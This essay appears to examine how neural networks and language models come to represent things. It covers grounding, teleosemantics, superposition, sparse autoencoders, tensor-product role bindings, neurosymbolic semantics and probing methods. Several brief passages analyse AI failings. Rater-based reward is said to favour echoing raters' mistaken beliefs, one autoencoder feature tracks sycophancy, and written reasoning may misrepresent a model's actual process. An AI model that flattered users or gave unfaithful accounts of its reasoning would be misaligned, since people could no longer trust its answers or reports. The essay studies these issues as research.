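As Landau and Keren explain, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content when it is created. It gains content as it acts, gets feedback and repeats what succeeded. This is a reasonable compromise, since a creature that has not yet acted has no successes or failures for its contents to explain. The plant example shows why some critics think Shea's conditions for representation are too weak.

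A network whose random starting weights happen to equal those of a trained network is a closer counterpart to Swampman than an ordinary copy, whose weights come from a network that underwent training. It would give the same answers as the trained network, but on a historical theory only the trained network has contents. On Shea's theory, the untrained network could acquire contents through later training, or perhaps because people keep it running for its usefulness.

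### Maps that fit too much

According to structural theories, a state's content comes from its place in a set of states whose arrangement matches that of the things they represent. The length and direction of a honeybee's waggle dance, for example, vary with the distance and direction of nectar. Vectors can match a domain in a similar way. The vector for red might be closer to the vector for orange than to the vector for green, just as red is more similar to orange than to green.

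The trouble is that such matches are too easy to find, an objection that goes back to Max Newman in 1928. Take any set of internal states with some relation R between them, and any equally large set of objects. Pair them off however you like, and write f(a) for the object paired with state a. Then define a relation S between the objects:

S(f(a), f(b)) holds exactly when R(a, b) holds

The pairing now preserves the structure by construction. Four states can be paired with four cities in 24 ways, and each pairing perfectly matches some relation between the cities.

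Allowing only relations that matter independently, such as distance or similarity, still doesn't determine what a state is about. Five vectors in a row would fit five temperatures, ages or musical pitches equally well. Even fixing the domain isn't always enough, because a map and its mirror image have the same distances, so distances alone cannot determine which side is east.

Structural theorists reply that the system must use the match. For Millikan, the right reading of the dance is the one that explains how bees have found nectar by following it, and Shea also requires that the system be able to exploit the correspondence. That solves the problem, but it makes structure only part of the theory. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) reach this conclusion about language models. They accept that the vectors for colour words line up with the colours, but deny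 that this is enough to make the vectors refer to colours.

They suggest a possible exception for logical words, since the meaning of "and" or "or" may consist entirely in its relations to other expressions. But these relations alone don't settle which word is "and" and which is "or", the same ambiguity that arose for single McCulloch–Pitts units. Swapping true and false throughout a system of "and", "or" and "not" exchanges "and" with "or" but leaves the overall pattern of relations unchanged. Telling the two apart requires knowing which value the system treats as true.

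### Representation as a tool for explaining

These theories all assume that "represents" names a special property that some states have. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, proposes starting instead with how the word helps scientists. He argues that it lets them use the structure of one domain as a model of another. Someone who finds a computer on a beach can work out its circuits by treating electrical signals as 1s and 0s and groups of components as logic gates. Researchers did something similar with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated astronomical relationships. They used the Moon's uneven motion to model how one of the device's parts, a pin in a slot, moves.

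Such views are deflationary because they require no further fact about whether the pin really represents the Moon. A deflationist could accept two answers about what the frog's internal state represents. "Food" helps explain why the tongue mechanism evolved, and "small, dark, moving thing" is better for predicting what the frog will snap at.

Richmond's account, like Dehghani's reading of McCulloch and Pitts, does not explain how the thoughts of the people doing the explaining get their content. Richmond can reply that he is explaining a scientific practice, and that a model of a mechanism's causal structure can be accurate or inaccurate whatever one thinks about content. That may be all interpretability researchers need to predict how a network will behave, but it does not settle whether a chatbot is itself wrong about Paris or has merely produced a sentence that its readers would count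 as wrong.

### Words without things

The question of whether a computer's symbols can mean anything to the computer is older than language models. Stevan Harnad named it the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He compared it to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more words the learner doesn't understand. Harnad proposed connecting a program's symbols to two kinds of sensory representation: copies of the shapes that objects project onto the senses, and detectors for the features that distinguish one category from another.

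Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only moves the problem, because the internal image a symbol is connected to is itself a representation. They list five things that researchers call grounding: connections to the world, to sensory and motor states, to other words, to the shared understanding in a conversation, and to a store of facts. They argue that only the first, referential grounding, solves Harnad's problem. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but considers the problem unsolved.

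To show that senses are not enough, they imagine implants that record everything millions of people perceive and do from birth, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The model would connect the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick, but like a language model, it would have learned only from records that people left behind.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and then cuts the cable and answers one speaker in the other's place. Bender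 and Koller expected the octopus to fail at questions about objects it had never perceived, such as how to build a coconut catapult.

The prediction looks wrong, because language models often answer such questions plausibly, but the argument does not depend on it. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version, the octopus's "coconut" still seems not to be about coconuts, even if the islanders never notice the change.

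They reply that people also refer to things they have never encountered. Hardly anyone has been in contact with enriched uranium, yet people can talk about it successfully because a chain of books and teachers connects them to those who have. Training text gives a language model a similar connection. They also deny that form and meaning are as separate as Bender and Koller suppose. People tend to describe events in the order they happened, as in "veni, vidi, vici", so even word order carries information about the world.

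The comparison with uranium is imperfect because someone who reads about uranium has already handled metals and heavy objects, whereas a text-only model has learned every word through other words. In a 2026 blog post about the published version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that this complete dependence on human intermediaries is a substantial difference. The difference does not refute their view, though, because testimony can pass reference along a chain of any length. Bender and Koller's defenders would have to explain why a learner needs some direct contact of its own.

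*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a different objection by asking what grounding achieves if it is not evidence that the model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that some of the model's states have content, and say explicitly that this does not require understanding, consciousness or a mind. A reader of their post, Wojciech Kryszak, pointed out that engineers also tune the internal states of a simple feedback controller to guide successful behaviour. A teleosemanticist may have to accept that the controller has a little content too. That is tolerable if "content" means so little, but then showing that a language model has content settles less than people might hope.

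### What training rewards

On a historical theory, whether a network's internal states are about anything depends on whether training is the right kind of history. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), a conference abstract, doubts that it is, since networks do not undergo natural selection and it is unclear whether training counts as genuine learning. Natural selection acts on a population whose members reproduce, while gradient descent adjusts the weights of one network. But several theorists already accept functions that arise without reproduction. Dretske appealed to conditioning, and Justin Garson argues that it is enough for some things to persist while others do not.

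A circuit meets Garson's condition if training preserved it because it reduced errors, but not if it is a by-product. Suppose a layer carries information about an author's nationality, but this information never helped reduce the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. On a historical theory, the layer does not represent nationality, however accurately a probe can predict it from the layer. Developers can save the weights at many stages of training, so they have a better record of this history than biologists have of the frog's evolution.

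If training does give states functions, the next issue is what it rewards. A language model first learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It assigns a probability p to each possible token, and its loss is:

loss = −log₂ p(the token that actually comes next)

Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 80% and "Sydney" 10%. If the text continues with "Canberra", the loss is about 0.32 bits. If the writer made the common mistake and wrote "Sydney", the loss is about 3.32 bits, and training pushes the model towards the mistake, because the loss depends on what the writer wrote and not on whether it is true.

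Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that predicting tokens is a function concerned with language, and their main argument relies on later training. Developers ask people to rank a model's answers, partly for truthfulness, and train the model to give answers that people would rank highly. States that help it answer truthfully persist because they carry information about the world. They also allow, more tentatively, that in narrow domains such as board games, prediction alone may be enough to make a model's states about the world.

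Human raters complicate this argument. Suppose they judge answers to 100 questions and are mistaken about 10 of them. A model that always tells the truth satisfies them 90 times, and a model that tells them what they believe satisfies them 100 times. On the 10 questions they get wrong, the reward favours tracking their beliefs over the truth. The abstract makes the general point that the state of the world has to explain the selection, not people's representations of it.

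Some kinds of training depend less on opinion. For example, a program can check whether code that a model wrote passes a test. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention recent robot models that learn from images, language and records of movement, in which some internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully. Success at a task such as picking up a cup does not depend on what people have written about cups.

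### Text or world

Even if training gives a state a function, the problem of Dretske's bacteria remains. A chain leads from the city of Paris to the people who know it, to what they write, to the word "Paris" in the training data, and to a vector in the model. The vector could represent any of the earlier links, and the theories differ on which.

A simple causal theory suggests that the vector is about the word rather than the city, because the word triggers it. Asymmetric dependence gives a mixed answer. If the city had never existed, nobody would have written about it and the model would not have learned that vector. But after training, the word would still trigger the vector even if the city disappeared.

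On Neander's rule for such chains, the frog's signal represents small moving objects rather than patterns of light, because selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the objects, and not the other way round. She proposed the rule for perception. If it is extended to a model trained only to predict text, the order seems to be reversed, because tracking the city was useful only as a means of predicting words. The model's internal state would then represent text. If the reward depends on getting facts right, producing the right words becomes the means, and the state would represent the city.

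On Millikan's approach, what an internal state is about depends on what had to be true for the rest of the network to succeed. For the network to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" correctly, writers had to continue the phrase with "Paris". They did so because the tower is there, but the model can do just as well with Sherlock Holmes's address, for which there is no fact beyond what people have written. Structure does not settle whether a state is about the world or about what people write either. The arrangement of the colour vectors fits both the colours and the way people use colour words, since the colours helped to shape that use.

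According to the conference abstract, if the contents of a language model's internal states turn out to be text, the model represents how certain groups of people represent the world, and explaining its behaviour would differ fundamentally from explaining an animal's. A deflationist would ask whether describing the states as about text or as about the world better predicts the model's behaviour. The predictions differ most on topics where people often write falsehoods.

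Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's contents match no human concept because different pressures shaped them. A modest precedent is the frog's eye, which, if Neander is right, detects small, dark, moving things, a category for which people have no everyday word. Similarly, "Paris" may be only a rough translation of what a language model's vector represents.

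## How learned networks encode structured ideas

A language model's vector for "Paris" is a pattern across thousands of units, whereas each proposition in a McCulloch–Pitts net had its own neuron. Early work on image classifiers suggested a similar one-to-one match, with single units that seemed to stand for red or for a vertical edge. As Williams and colleagues recount, researchers came to doubt this match as networks grew. Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and a single feature often affects many units.

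A network can represent concepts in an orderly way even when no single unit stands for one concept. Suppose a layer has two units, and a cat in the picture sets them to (0.6, 0.8) while a car sets them to (−0.8, 0.6). Each unit's value depends on both objects, but the two directions are at right angles, so a later unit with weights 0.6 and 0.8 receives a weighted sum of 1 from the cat and 0 from the car.

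### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis generalises this example. According to the hypothesis, a network encodes each concept as a vector, and a layer's activations are the sum of the vectors for all the concepts present. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write it as:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here h is the vector of activations and each c is the vector for one concept. For example, in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), if the vector for "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), then the vector for "dogs jump" is their sum, (2.6, 1.5). Some versions of the formula multiply each concept's vector by a number for how strongly the concept is present.

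Several popular methods assume that networks represent concepts as vectors that add together. If they do, a weighted sum of activations can detect a concept, and adding a concept's vector to the activations can insert it. Differences between vectors can also represent relations. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen", although later work questioned how well such analogies hold.

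### More features than dimensions

A layer with 500 units has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model probably needs to represent many more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues explored in toy models, networks fit in the extra features by using directions that are only nearly at right angles.

A two-dimensional example is enough to show the drawback of representing more features than there are dimensions. Suppose three features lie 120 degrees apart, with cat at (1, 0), car at (−0.5, 0.87) and cup at (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, a later unit uses that feature's direction as its weights and outputs zero if the weighted sum is negative.

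| Features present | Layer's vector | Cat reading | Car reading | Cup reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| cat, car and cup | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the crowding does no harm. When two are present, the correct features appear at half strength, and when all three are present, their vectors cancel and the layer loses all of them. Superposition therefore suits features that seldom occur together, as is true of many concepts. Few sentences, for example, mention both Rwanda and teapots. Larger spaces can also hold more features with little interference, because the number of directions that overlap only slightly grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

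### What a sparse autoencoder extracts

If features overlap in this way, inspecting units one at a time will not find them. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to unpack them. It turns a vector of activations h into a much longer list of numbers f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from the list:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1 in the original activation space. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the total activation:

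|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The penalty keeps most of the numbers at zero for any given input. Another common version keeps only the k largest numbers.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) reviews the best-known application, a 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, but the interpretations came from Claude itself. One unit responded to both texts about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, and when the researchers amplified that unit, Claude kept bringing up the bridge.

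The catalogue was imprecise and incomplete. Other bridges could activate the Golden Gate unit, and only just over half of London's boroughs had their own units. Chalmers also points out that some units may not stand for concepts. One was active when the model was being sycophantic, but a person can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even without having the concept.

A more basic problem is that an autoencoder can rebuild activations perfectly from the wrong parts. Suppose a network encodes three colours and three shapes as six perpendicular directions of length 1. An autoencoder with six units represents a red circle by activating "red" and "circle" at strength 1 each, for a total of 2. An autoencoder with nine units can have one for each coloured shape. Its "red circle" unit points halfway between red and circle and needs a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct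 the activations perfectly, so a penalty on total strength favours the autoencoder with nine units, even though it has no unit for the colour that red circles and red squares share.

Zhang and McCoy also found that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without reliably finding the expected parts. They trained autoencoders on simple sentences and checked whether the units matched particular words in particular positions, such as "actor" as the subject. For ModernBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors, the autoencoder captured 98% of the variation in the activations but scored only 73% on matching, where an uninformative unit would score about 50%. For GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, the matching score was 98%. Zhang and McCoy chose the list of expected parts themselves, so an autoencoder with a low score may still have found real structure.

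### The strong feature hypothesis

There is good evidence that networks encode many features as directions. Results like the Golden Gate unit encouraged a bolder idea, the strong feature hypothesis, which adds that everything a network computes is an operation on such directions and that each direction stands for something a person could understand on its own. If so, a long enough list of features would describe the network completely, and developers could check its safety by going through the list.

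One difficulty is deciding which list of features describes the network. Depending on their settings, autoencoders find a few coarse features or many fine ones, such as one unit for dogs or a unit for each breed. Researchers often treat this "feature splitting" as a failure to find the network's true features. Williams and colleagues question whether there is one true decomposition. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to explain. This argument is a good defence of autoencoders as tools, but accepting it means giving up the idea that one list of features could be the complete description.

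Any list of this kind may also omit important states. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but a unit that keeps count would look meaningless to anyone comparing its activity with the input text. Other knowledge may have no state of its own. If a chess program ranks a move highest because it searched thousands of continuations, the reason for the ranking is a fact about the whole search.

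Even a correct label does not fully explain what a unit responds to. A unit labeled "Arabic" might depend on the alphabet or on grammar. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) similarly argue in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* that circuits built from autoencoder units show which features influence which others on a particular input, but not what function the network computes from them. The autoencoder is also a new network that only approximates the original.

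These objections do not affect the weak claim, and researchers still find autoencoders useful for exploring a model and forming hypotheses about it. Fewer of them now expect a catalogue of features to fully explain a model. In August 2026, Zhang and McCoy wrote that the efficacy of autoencoders "remains debated".

### Who bit whom

A list of active features also leaves out how the features fit together. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used this to challenge neural networks. Anyone who can think that the dog bites the man can also think that the man bites the dog. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that this is because both thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements. If each proposition had its own neuron, a network could represent either thought without being able to represent the other. They concluded that a network could match human thought only by implementing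 a system of symbols, in which case the symbols would explain the thought and the neurons would be a detail of how the system was built.

A plain sum of concept vectors fails this challenge. Let dog = (1, 0) and man = (0, 1), and leave out "bites", which adds the same vector to both sentences:

"dog bites man" = (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1)

"man bites dog" = (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1)

The vectors are identical, so no later stage can recover who bit whom. In the late 1980s, Paul Smolensky, another cognitive scientist, proposed a solution called the tensor product representation. It pairs each element of a structure, called a filler, with a role. Here the roles are agent, the one who bites, and patient, the one bitten. Roles also have vectors. Let agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1).

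To bind a filler to a role, one takes their outer product, written ⊗. This is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the filler's i-th number times the role's j-th number. The representation of the sentence is the sum of its bindings. In this table, a semicolon separates the two rows of each matrix:

| | "dog bites man" | "man bites dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | dog ⊗ agent = [1 0; 0 0] | man ⊗ agent = [0 0; 1 0] |
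| Patient | man ⊗ patient = [0 0; 0 1] | dog ⊗ patient = [0 1; 0 0] |
| Sum | [1 0; 0 1] | [0 1; 1 0] |

The two sums differ, and a later stage can recover the agent from each. Multiplying the matrix for "dog bites man" by the agent vector (1, 0) gives (1, 0), the vector for dog. The same multiplication for "man bites dog" gives (0, 1), the vector for man.

Each word can be recovered exactly as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, so the role vectors don't have to be at right angles. For example, if patient were (1, 1), the matrix for "dog bites man" would be [1 0; 1 1], and multiplying it by (1, −1) would still give dog. If agent and patient had the same vector, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would have the same matrix.

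A plain sum could also distinguish the roles if "dog as agent" and "dog as patient" had separate, unrelated vectors. But 10,000 words and 20 roles would then require 200,000 vectors, whereas binding requires 10,020. Separate vectors would also leave Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection unresolved, since a network could learn the vector for "dog as agent" without learning one for "dog as patient".

### Looking for roles in trained networks

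Smolensky's scheme shows how someone could build structure into a network. McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, tested whether ordinary networks learn something like it by themselves. Their method, DISCOVER, starts with the researchers choosing fillers and roles for a set of inputs. They then fit an equation to the network's activations:

E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Fitting adjusts the filler vectors f, the role vectors r, and the numbers W and b, which convert the summed matrix into a vector of the right length. The researchers then replace the network's activations with the equation's output and check whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

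The first networks copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. For every task and type of network, the replacement preserved the whole output for at least 97% of lists on average when each letter's role was its position counted from both ends. When all letters shared one role, the replacement did badly on these tasks but well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant.

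McCoy and colleagues then examined seven open language models with up to 27 billion parameters. They used the activations at the full stop, where a model could have gathered information about the whole sentence. For simple sentences such as "The photographer called the teacher", roles for subject, verb and object gave a perfect result. In more varied sentences, roles based on word order worked better than roles based on grammar. A separate network decoded these activations into words, so the test could not show that the language models themselves used the structure.

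A further experiment addressed this with GPT-OSS-20b by replacing the model's activations at every layer for all of the input except the fixed wording of each task. The tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting English sentences. With roles tailored to the task, such as "adjective describing the object", accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points.

They also edited individual bindings. For "−2 + 3 × −4", they subtracted the binding for 3 and added one for 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 98% of the time, and the average across 31 types of edit was 90%. Another type moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists". In two of the sentence tasks, edits based on grammar worked well and edits based only on word order mostly failed, so the model uses grammatical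 roles in those tasks.

The equation has so many adjustable numbers that it could store each pair of filler and role separately. To test for this, McCoy and colleagues left some pairs out while fitting, such as the letter C in third position. If every pair had an unrelated vector, the other pairs would not help predict the missing ones, and with three pairs missing, the best available guess would be right one time in six. The equation did far better than guessing for all the networks except one type of transformer on the interleaving task and GPT-OSS-20b on arithmetic.

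Zhang and McCoy used equations of the same form to explain why other interpretability methods work. Their inputs were sequences of six numbers and sentences like "the actor will see the chef". In small recurrent networks (networks with loops), replacing the activations preserved the output 99.97% of the time. The equation captured over 90% of the variation in the activations of three models designed to produce sentence vectors, but for three general language models the guaranteed minimum was only 60%.

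Bindings explain additive analogies directly. Write ⟨2 1 7⟩ for a network's vector for the sequence 2, 1, 7. Then:

⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ = ⟨2 5 7⟩

The 3s cancel in the first position, the 1s in the second, and the 0s in the third. Zhang and McCoy also used the bindings to construct linear probes and sparse autoencoders without the usual training, and these performed about as well as trained ones. A unit that responds to "actor as subject" may therefore be a compound of "actor" and "subject", even if an autoencoder represents it as a single feature.

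In both studies, people had to choose the roles in advance, and the inputs followed a few templates. A good fit shows only that the chosen roles are sufficient. For example, positions counted from both ends would fit a network that counts only from the left. The studies also do not explain how networks produce these vectors, since GPT-OSS-20b has no component that computes outer products. Several related binding schemes would fit equally well.

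Structured activations do not guarantee systematic behaviour. Kim and Linzen found in 2020 that networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop orderly vectors only for the combinations in its training data. If so, Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge still partly applies, because a person who understands "hedgehog" can use it in either position.

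McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks approximate symbol systems without fully implementing them. One of their arguments is based on a network they trained to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS-20b's activations at the full stop. It succeeded 71% of the time with the real activations and 96% of the time with the equation's approximations of those activations. They infer that the real activations contain a noisy version of an exact structure. But the equation may instead be removing information about something else, such as which words are likely to come next, that interfered with this task.

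### Reading formulas from the weights

McCulloch and Pitts wanted to calculate from a net's wiring which logical formula each neuron computes. Adler and colleagues attempt something similar with trained networks, using the weights and no activations. In one experiment they generated a random formula with 16 true-or-false inputs:

(x₃ and x₁₁) or (x₉ and x₁₃) or … or (x₁ and x₁₄)

The formula had eight pairs, and each input appeared in one of them. They trained a network with 16 hidden units to output whether the formula was true. After training, both inputs in a pair had positive weights to the same group of hidden units. For x₃ and x₁₁, these were units 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Each unit in the group computes a soft version of "and":

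ReLU(x₃ + x₁₁ − b)

If b is 1, the result is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Training finds other values of b, so the result is a matter of degree. The output unit then combines the evidence from all the groups in a soft "or".

The groups overlap, and unit 4 belongs to four of them. The network can still distinguish pairs because different groups share few units. For example, x₃ and x₄ jointly excite only units 0 and 4, whereas x₃ and x₁₁ jointly excite all six units in their group. Some hidden units also have negative weights to the output, which help cancel false signals.

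The network had 16 units, more than enough to give each of the eight pairs its own, so lack of space cannot explain this overlap. Adler and colleagues suggest that overlapping solutions greatly outnumber non-overlapping ones, so gradient descent is more likely to find an overlapping one. They present this as a hypothesis, but the experiment does show that units can be polysemantic even when a network has room for all its features.

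For formulas of this type, a simple procedure recovers the pairs from the first layer's weights. It takes the weights' absolute values and matches each input with the input whose values correlate most with its own. When the network had enough training data to learn its formula well, the procedure found nearly every pair.

However, the procedure requires the researchers to know that the formula consists of pairs joined by "and". McCulloch and Pitts's method doesn't require this knowledge, but it works only for their on-off neurons. Most of Adler and colleagues' networks had only one hidden layer. In tests with four inputs per group, training errors began to build up once the formula had about as many groups as the network had hidden units. Adler and colleagues suggest that soft logical formulas are central to much larger networks, but they acknowledge that this is speculative.

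### When a network is a model of a theory

Adler and colleagues knew which formula to look for. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) ask more generally when a network's states count as a model of a logical theory. They work in neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logic. In logic, an interpretation assigns true or false to every proposition, and a model of a theory is an interpretation in which all the theory's statements are true. The theory "A if and only if B" has two models, one in which A and B are both true and one in which both are false.

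To connect a network with a theory, their definition requires three choices:

- An encoding map assigns interpretations to the network's states. The simplest map gives each proposition its own unit and treats 1 as true and 0 as false.
- Only some states count. In a network with loops, these are the states it eventually settles into, including any cycle. In a network without loops, they are its pairs of inputs and outputs.
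- An aggregation rule combines the interpretations from those states, for example by taking their union.

M(N) is the resulting set of interpretations, and M(L) is the set of the theory's models. The network is a "neural model" of the theory if M(N) is a nonempty subset of M(L). In the usual simplified version of the definition, the network is a "semantic encoding" of the theory if the two sets are equal.

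d'Avila Garcez and Odense's example is a network with two units, A and B, that always ends up alternating between both on and both off. The union of these states is exactly the set of models of "A if and only if B", so the network encodes that theory. It is also a neural model of "if A then B", but it does not encode that theory, which also allows A to be false while B is true. If the aggregation rule took the intersection instead, the set would be empty, because no interpretation makes A both true and false.

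Intersection is the better rule when each state determines only part of the answer. For example, a network that predicts which of two handwritten digits is smaller makes one comparison at a time, so combining its outputs means keeping only the interpretations that agree with all of them.

Whether a network encodes a theory depends heavily on the encoding map. If a network settles into a single state, someone could map that state to the models of any theory, and the network would count as encoding it. D'Avila Garcez and Odense compare this with the philosopher John Searle's remark that, if any mapping is allowed, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar. Newman made much the same objection to structural theories of content. D'Avila Garcez and Odense respond that only some maps should count, but the field has no general conditions for choosing them.

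Their definition also gives hidden units no meaning. Under a natural map for Adler and colleagues' network, the definition would require only that the output agree with the formula for all 65,536 possible inputs. Another network with the same outputs would also meet the definition, even if it worked quite differently inside, as the two networks that drew the same skull did. The definition can therefore establish that a network's behaviour conforms to a theory without showing that the network represents the theory internally.

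Researchers also use logic to train networks, by penalizing outputs that violate a set of logical rules. This can produce reasoning shortcuts, in which a network satisfies the rules in an unintended way. For example, if every training example shows a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3, and the only rule is that the digits must add up to 5, a network can satisfy the rule by reading each 2 as a 3 and each 3 as a 2.

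### From propositions to beliefs and goals

Even if researchers find a proposition in a network, they may not know how the network uses it. Chalmers distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which looks for concepts, from propositional interpretability, which looks for propositional attitudes, such as belief, desire or supposition, that relate a system to a proposition. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the proposition could be "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude also matters, because a system that represents an earthquake as having happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal.

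Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the list might include the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Currently active attitudes would be in the network's activations. Standing beliefs, such as that Paris is the capital of France, would be in its weights even when the conversation is about something else.

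He finds that current methods recover different parts of such a list:

| Method | What it can recover | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing, which restores activations to find where a fact is stored | A fact chosen in advance | Results depend on wording, and goals are not covered |
| Probes for propositions | Whether a chosen proposition is true in the situation described | Training needs known answers, and goals are not covered |
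| Probes for bindings | Several simple propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy | The types of name and relation must be chosen in advance |
| Sparse autoencoders | An open-ended list of features, many of them concepts | How concepts combine, and usually the attitude |
| Chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering | Whole propositions, sometimes with goals and probabilities | The text may be incomplete or misrepresent the actual process |

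After researchers changed a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when they asked it about a tower in Rome, it did not name the Eiffel Tower. Chalmers infers that the editing method had not found a robust representation of the proposition.

The 2026 work on roles helps with one gap in the table by offering an account of how concepts combine into propositions, but it does not yet help with attitudes. A model might bind "dog" to agent and "man" to patient whether the prompt is a report that a dog bit a man or a request to suppose that one did, and DISCOVER's equation has no separate term for this difference.

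Some critics deny that AI systems can have beliefs. Chalmers avoids this dispute by defining generalised attitudes that do not require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. This keeps the project open to people who disagree about minds, but a complete log of such attitudes would not show whether the system believes anything in the ordinary sense.

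Another objection is that more than one set of attitudes may fit the same behaviour. Suppose a software assistant declines to run a command. It may have the goal of keeping a file and represent the command as deleting it, or it may have no goal concerning the file and represent the command as one that would fail. An intervention could distinguish these explanations. If a researcher changed only the state that represents the command as deleting the file, the assistant should now run the command if it was protecting the file, but should still decline if it expected the command to fail.

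## How researchers test whether a network uses a representation

The test for the software assistant works only if researchers know which internal state to change. Good performance doesn't show that such a state exists. Yetman imagines a driver who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never taken. She may get there by using a map, but she could also try every road, or turn right at every junction in a city where that happens to work. To look inside a network, researchers usually start with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a feature from the network's activations.

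Suppose researchers want to know whether the first hidden layer of a translation network carries information about the language of its input. They run English and French sentences through the network, record the layer's activations and label each record with the language. They then train a probe, a classifier that receives only the activations, to predict the label. If the probe labels new sentences correctly, the layer carries information about the language.

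### When the probe does the work

A probe can succeed by computing something that the network never computes. For example, a layer might have one unit for whether A is true and another for whether B is true. A probe with its own hidden layer can learn to report whether exactly one of A and B is true, but a linear probe can't, because it works like a single threshold unit. Researchers therefore prefer small, usually linear probes. Yetman compares the probe to a child on a scavenger hunt and the network to an adult, who can surely follow any clues the child can.

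A probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is missing, because a more powerful probe might find it. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding suggests trying several families of probes and selecting the smallest successful model in each.

Even a linear probe can fit meaningless labels. With 500 activations per sentence and only 100 sentences, some set of weights will almost always reproduce the training labels, even if they are random. Testing the probe on new sentences exposes most such cases. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang added "control tasks", which give each word an arbitrary label that it keeps wherever it occurs, so that a probe can do well only by memorising words. A probe that scores as well on the arbitrary labels as on the real ones is too powerful to be informative.

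These controls do not show which of two correlated features the probe is detecting. If all the French sentences in the data were longer than the English ones, the probe might be detecting length. Yetman replies that an indirect correlation can still matter. Neurons in the early visual cortex respond most directly to patterns on the retina, yet the brain uses their signals to identify objects. That is true, but those signals matter because of how later stages of the brain use them, and a probe does not test how later stages of a network use a signal.

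### From information to use

In 2023 Harding proposed three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property in a given task:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Yetman's account has four conditions, which are meant to be jointly sufficient but perhaps not necessary:

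| Condition | What it requires | How to test it in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The state carries information about the feature | Train a probe |
| Exploitability | The system can make use of that information | Keep the probe simpler than the network |
| Behaviour | Exploiting the information enables robust behaviour related to the feature | Change the state and vary the circumstances |
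| Role | The state is part of the mechanism behind that behaviour | Change or remove the state |

The last condition keeps the account from counting everything as a representation. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the print shop. To a driver who navigates by it, the map represents the streets but not the ink, because nothing the driver does depends on the ink.

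To show that a network uses a representation, an intervention has to produce the right kind of change. If a layer carries information about parts of speech, then erasing that information should make the model's sentences less grammatical. If the model instead starts confusing dogs with horses, the layer has some other function. If nothing changes, the layer may still matter, because another part of the network may perform the same function. Yetman compares this to a house struck by lightning during a kitchen fire, where preventing only one of the two would not have saved the house. Researchers can test for this in a network by rerunning the same input with each suspected cause removed separately, then with both removed.

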